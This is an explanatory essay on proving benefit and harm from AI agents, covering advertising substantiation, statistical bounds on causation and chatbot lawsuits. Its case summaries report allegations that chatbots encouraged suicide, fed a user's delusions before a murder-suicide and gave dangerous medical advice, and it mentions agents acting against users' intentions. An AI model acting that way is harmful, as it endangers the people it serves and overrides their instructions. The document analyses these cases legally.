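The last claim in the table is the strongest because it concerns one person on one occasion, but it is sometimes the easiest to support. If Ana never reads her phone bills, and the agent notices that her phone company charged her twice and gets $60 back, we can be fairly sure that she is $60 better off. Booking her a $200 hotel room with a list price of $260 saves her $60 only if she would otherwise have paid the list price for that room.

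### What advertisers must be able to prove

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission enforces a ban on deceptive business practices. Under its 1984 policy on substantiation, an advertiser must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. An advertiser who mentions a particular kind of proof, such as by writing "studies show", must have that proof. Otherwise, the evidence required depends on the type of product and claim, how much consumers gain if the claim is true, what happens if it is false, how easily the company could get evidence, and how much evidence experts would expect. A company that can switch its agent on and off at random for thousands of users can get evidence easily, which is a good reason to expect the company to have it.

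This requirement also applies to testimonials. Under the FTC's endorsement guides, a customer's story about a central feature of a product usually implies that other customers can expect similar results. If Ana says in an advertisement that her agent saved her $500, but the average saving is $200, the company must clearly disclose what users can generally expect. A note that "results may vary" is unlikely to be enough. The guides also bar a company from using an endorsement to make a claim it could not lawfully make itself, and Ana's belief that she saved $500, even if sincere, is not evidence that she did.

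The FTC has applied these principles to DoNotPay, a consumer AI service marketed as a "robot lawyer". The service drafted legal documents and helped people dispute charges. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. The FTC's January 2025 order bars DoNotPay from claiming without evidence that it does.

The National Advertising Division's decision in *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) is a closer parallel to "12 hours". The division is part of the American advertising industry's system of self-regulation, so its decisions are recommendations. Microsoft had advertised that 67%, 70% and 75% of users said they were more productive over 6, 10 and more than 10 weeks with Copilot, its AI assistant for office programs. The figures came from a survey of 885 business users, who rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale.

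The division found that the survey measured how productive people felt, so its results did not support an objective claim about productivity. Although the claim used the word "say", its exact percentages and numbers of weeks still made it an objective one. The division also noted that people know Copilot is meant to make them productive, which may bias their answers. It recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis. Microsoft disagreed with some of the conclusions but agreed to follow the recommendations.

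Even the increase from 67% to 75% could arise without anyone becoming more productive. Suppose 67 out of 100 new users feel more productive. If 11 of the other 33 stop using Copilot, 67 of the remaining 89 feel more productive, which is 75%.

Microsoft withdrew several stronger claims during the inquiry, including "Daily Time Saved: 420 hours" and a claim that people completed everyday tasks 29% faster. The division therefore did not review them or establish what evidence would have been enough. According to the decision, evidence need not be perfect, but a numerical claim should be no more precise than the data behind it. A figure of 12 hours based on an assumed 5 minutes per email would be hard to defend by that standard.

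Claims about safety need support too. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, mainly for making unfounded claims that its products were safe. The alleged harms include encouragement of suicide, dangerous medical advice, poor tax advice and agents that act against their users' intentions. Florida had sued on similar grounds in June. A state can generally win a deception case by proving that the company's statements were misleading. Because this doesn't require proving what would have happened to any particular user, a regulator can act on evidence that would not win damages for anyone.

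Under the European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, courts and regulators can also require a business to prove a factual claim, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or inadequate.

### How courts connect a product to one person's injury

Someone who sues over an injury from a product must show that the product caused it. When the science is uncertain, as it often is with drugs and chemicals, American courts usually divide this question in two. General causation is whether the product can cause this kind of injury, and specific causation is whether it caused this plaintiff's injury.

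Randomized trials can provide good evidence of general causation, but detecting rare injuries requires very large trials. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm chatbots had almost no average effect on emotional health. If such a chatbot caused a severe crisis in 1 user out of 1,000, a trial with 2,028 people would include at most about two such crises, so it could easily miss the problem.

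The basic test for specific causation is that the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct. This is the same comparison as the individual effect, but the court only needs to find that causation is more likely than not. California and many other states use the term "substantial factor", which California's standard jury instructions define as a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but need not be the only cause.

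The California instructions usually add that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it, so the unobserved outcome matters under this test too. Courts make an exception when two independent causes were each enough to cause the harm, as when two fires merge and burn down a house. Otherwise, each person who started a fire could escape liability by arguing that the other fire would have burned down the house anyway.

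### The probability that the agent was necessary

Suppose a randomized trial finds that 3 in 1,000 people with an agent go bankrupt within a year, compared with 2 in 1,000 without it. The trial would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. One of the bankrupt users sues. The trial is good evidence that the agent can cause bankruptcy, but she must also show that it caused hers.

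The probability that she would have avoided bankruptcy without the agent is called the probability of causation, or the probability of necessity. The trial alone implies only that it lies between 1/3 and 1. These two cases fit the results equally well:

| Of 1,000 people | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Go bankrupt with or without the agent | 2 | 0 |
| Go bankrupt only with the agent | 1 | 3 |
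| Go bankrupt only without the agent | 0 | 2 |
| Never go bankrupt | 997 | 995 |

In case A, two of the three bankrupt users would have gone bankrupt anyway, so the probability that the agent caused the bankruptcy of a user chosen at random from the three is 1/3. In case B, the agent caused all three bankruptcies and prevented two other people from going bankrupt, so the probability is 1.

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived the general bounds. If the bad outcome has probability p₁ with the product and p₀ without it in randomized data, the probability of causation is at least

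(p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁

or zero if that is negative. It is at most (1 − p₀) ÷ p₁, or 1 if that is smaller. In the example, the lower bound is 0.001 ÷ 0.003 = 1/3. The upper formula gives about 333, so the upper bound is 1. These are the same bounds as for the share of users harmed, divided by the share of users who had the bad outcome.

If the product never prevents the outcome, the probability is exactly 1/3. That assumption is reasonable for a poison, but much less so for an agent that manages money, which could ruin some people and rescue others.

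As with the share of users harmed, data on people who choose for themselves can narrow these bounds. In an invented example from Tian and Pearl, a trial finds that 16 in 1,000 people die with a drug and 14 in 1,000 die without it, so the probability of causation is at least 2 ÷ 16, or 12.5%. Among 2,000 similar people who choose for themselves, 2 of the 1,000 who take the drug die, as do 28 of the 1,000 who don't. The trial predicts 28 deaths among all 2,000 if nobody takes the drug, and the non-takers already account for all 28. The two takers who died would therefore have survived without the drug, so the probability of causation for them is 1.

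This result requires extremely accurate data. If the true death rate without the drug were 15 in 1,000 instead of 14, we would expect 30 of the 2,000 to die without it, and the lower bound would fall to zero.

### The doubling of risk

Some American courts have required the lower bound on the probability of causation to exceed 50%. In a 1995 decision on the morning-sickness drug Bendectin, a federal appeals court required evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects. The reasoning is that if a drug exactly doubles a risk, half of the cases among its users would have occurred anyway, so a drug that more than doubles the risk is more likely than not to have caused any given case. If an agent raises the rate of bankruptcy from 2 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000, the probability of causation is at least 60% and the plaintiff passes the test, but she fails if the agent raises the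 rate only to 3 in 1,000.

If a study finds that a product more than doubles the risk of an injury, that is enough to show that the product more likely than not caused the plaintiff's injury, provided the study is sound and the plaintiff resembles the people in it. But a smaller increase doesn't show that causation is unlikely. If the risk rises by 50%, for example, the probability of causation is at least 1/3 but could be higher. Robins and Greenland (1989) made this objection in *The Probability of Causation under a Stochastic Model for Individual Risk*, arguing that group data can't determine the probability of causation without assumptions about how the product causes harm. One reason is that a product may bring forward an injury that would have come later.

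Suppose 2 in 1,000 people go bankrupt each year without an agent, at a steady rate. The agent makes every bankruptcy happen six months sooner, or immediately if it was less than six months away. In the first year, 3 in 1,000 users go bankrupt, because everyone who would have gone bankrupt within eighteen months now does so within twelve. Only one of those three bankruptcies is in excess of the usual rate, but the agent hastened all three. In the second year, the rate returns to 2 in 1,000, although the agent hastened those bankruptcies too. A strict doubling rule would reject all of these users' claims.

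Under the rule, everyone in a group also gets the same answer. If a million people use the agent and 3 in 1,000 go bankrupt, the agent causes at least 1,000 of the 3,000 bankruptcies, but the company pays nobody. If 5 in 1,000 go bankrupt, the company might have to pay all 5,000, even though the agent may have caused only 3,000 of the bankruptcies. Payments could instead be proportional to the probability of causation. A British compensation scheme for radiation workers with cancer makes partial payments when that probability is estimated to be at least 20% but below 50%.

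Evidence about the plaintiff can raise or lower the figure. A log recording that the agent put her savings into one failed investment against her instructions is much better evidence than an average over a million users. She would still have to show that she would not have lost the money some other way.

### How lawyers have argued causation in chatbot suits

Most of the recent suits concern conversations with chatbots, including some about suicide, but they raise the same problem. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that negligence and wrongful death claims will probably depend on causation and the facts of each case.

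Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. Goldman explains in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the court largely rejected a motion to dismiss her case. A court assumes at that stage that the alleged facts are true, so it had not found that the chatbot caused his death. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the companies agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle several families' suits, which left causation undecided.

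Many of the cases against OpenAI are now before one court in San Francisco. The court coordinated twelve of them in February, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that a judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August.

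In the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, both sides rely on his conversations with ChatGPT. The plaintiffs' *First Amended Complaint* alleges that ChatGPT worked to displace his connections with his family and that OpenAI's systems tracked his decline but never stopped it. OpenAI responds that his full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

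An earlier risk factor can weaken a claim by making it more likely that the injury would have happened anyway, but it can also strengthen the claim if it makes the person more susceptible to the product. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users of a product have an earlier risk factor. Without the product, one of the 100 and one of the other 900 would be injured. With it, two of the 100 and one of the 900 are injured. The probability of causation is then at least 1/2 for an injured user with the risk factor, while the lower bound for an injured user without it is zero.

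Lawyers have had a similar dispute in teenagers' suits against social media companies. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reports that the two sides disagreed about whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes. Such violence, rather than the product, could have caused their problems, or it could have made the product affect them more.

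Some plaintiffs look for the chatbot's words in the user's life. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, wrote a message about "the flourishing mind" on the back of a painting before he died. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" had come up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*). The shared wording is evidence that the conversations influenced how Mathias thought. His family's suit would also need evidence that he would otherwise have lived, which is much harder to find.

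When a user hurts someone else, a plaintiff has more steps to prove. A federal complaint alleges that ChatGPT convinced a user, Soelberg, that his mother was trying to kill him, and that he killed her and then himself as a result. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes the allegation that both died because ChatGPT expanded a delusional world he was "more than ready to believe". If he was, he might have become violent anyway. A court could also reach different conclusions about the two deaths. In April 2026 a judge allowed the case to continue alongside related state proceedings, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

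Proving but-for causation may still not be enough to establish liability. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. That defence could succeed even if the shooting would not have happened without ChatGPT.

Lawsuits over specific advice have a clearer alternative. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a claim that ChatGPT designed a schedule for a woman to reduce the medication keeping her alive. The obvious comparison is what would have happened if she had stayed on her usual dose.

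In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a man alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay medical care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs. He has to show that he would otherwise have seen a doctor sooner, and that earlier treatment would have prevented the clot. If there is an 80% chance that he would have seen a doctor sooner, and a 60% chance that treatment would then have worked, the chance that the advice caused the injury is 48%. This is less than even, although each step is more likely than not.

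A verdict against Meta and YouTube shows that jurors can accept that a digital product harmed one person. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* reports that a California judge let the verdict stand in June 2026. But the companies' motions relied mainly on free speech and on a federal law that protects online platforms, so the judge's order probably offers limited guidance on causation. The law firm also warns that courts may treat language models differently from social media, and that appeals courts have not settled the main legal questions.

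### The burden of proof and control of the logs

If the evidence can't show whether the agent helped or harmed Ana, whoever has the burden of proof loses. The company usually has that burden in advertising, where it must have evidence before claiming that the agent saved her money. Ana usually has it in an injury suit. The company could therefore be unable to show that the agent helped her, while she is unable to show that it harmed her.

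The company also controls much of the evidence. Ana may have her bank statements and some of her messages, but the company decides what to log and how long to keep it. In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) objected to parents being told that their child's last words belong to a corporation. Courts can order companies to hand over records. In April 2026, a California judge gave OpenAI until April 17 to provide a woman's lawyers with the chat logs of her former boyfriend, who she alleged was using ChatGPT to plan threats against her (Bloomberg Law, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*).

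Logs alone rarely establish general causation, because they contain no record of people without the agent. Usually only the company can run a large holdout, and it may prefer not to, because results that could support its advertising could also provide evidence for thousands of plaintiffs. Requiring the company to substantiate claims of safety as well as claims of benefit gives it a reason to run one anyway.

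The European Union's new Product Liability Directive changes who bears the risk of missing evidence. It explicitly covers software, including AI, and applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Someone who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume causation once the plaintiff shows that it is likely, though the company may try to rebut that presumption.

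These rules would help someone whose agent gave dangerous medical advice more than someone whose agent overpaid for hotels. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property or data. If Ana only overpaid, she would need to sue under another law, such as contract law, and might still have to prove what she would have spent without the agent.
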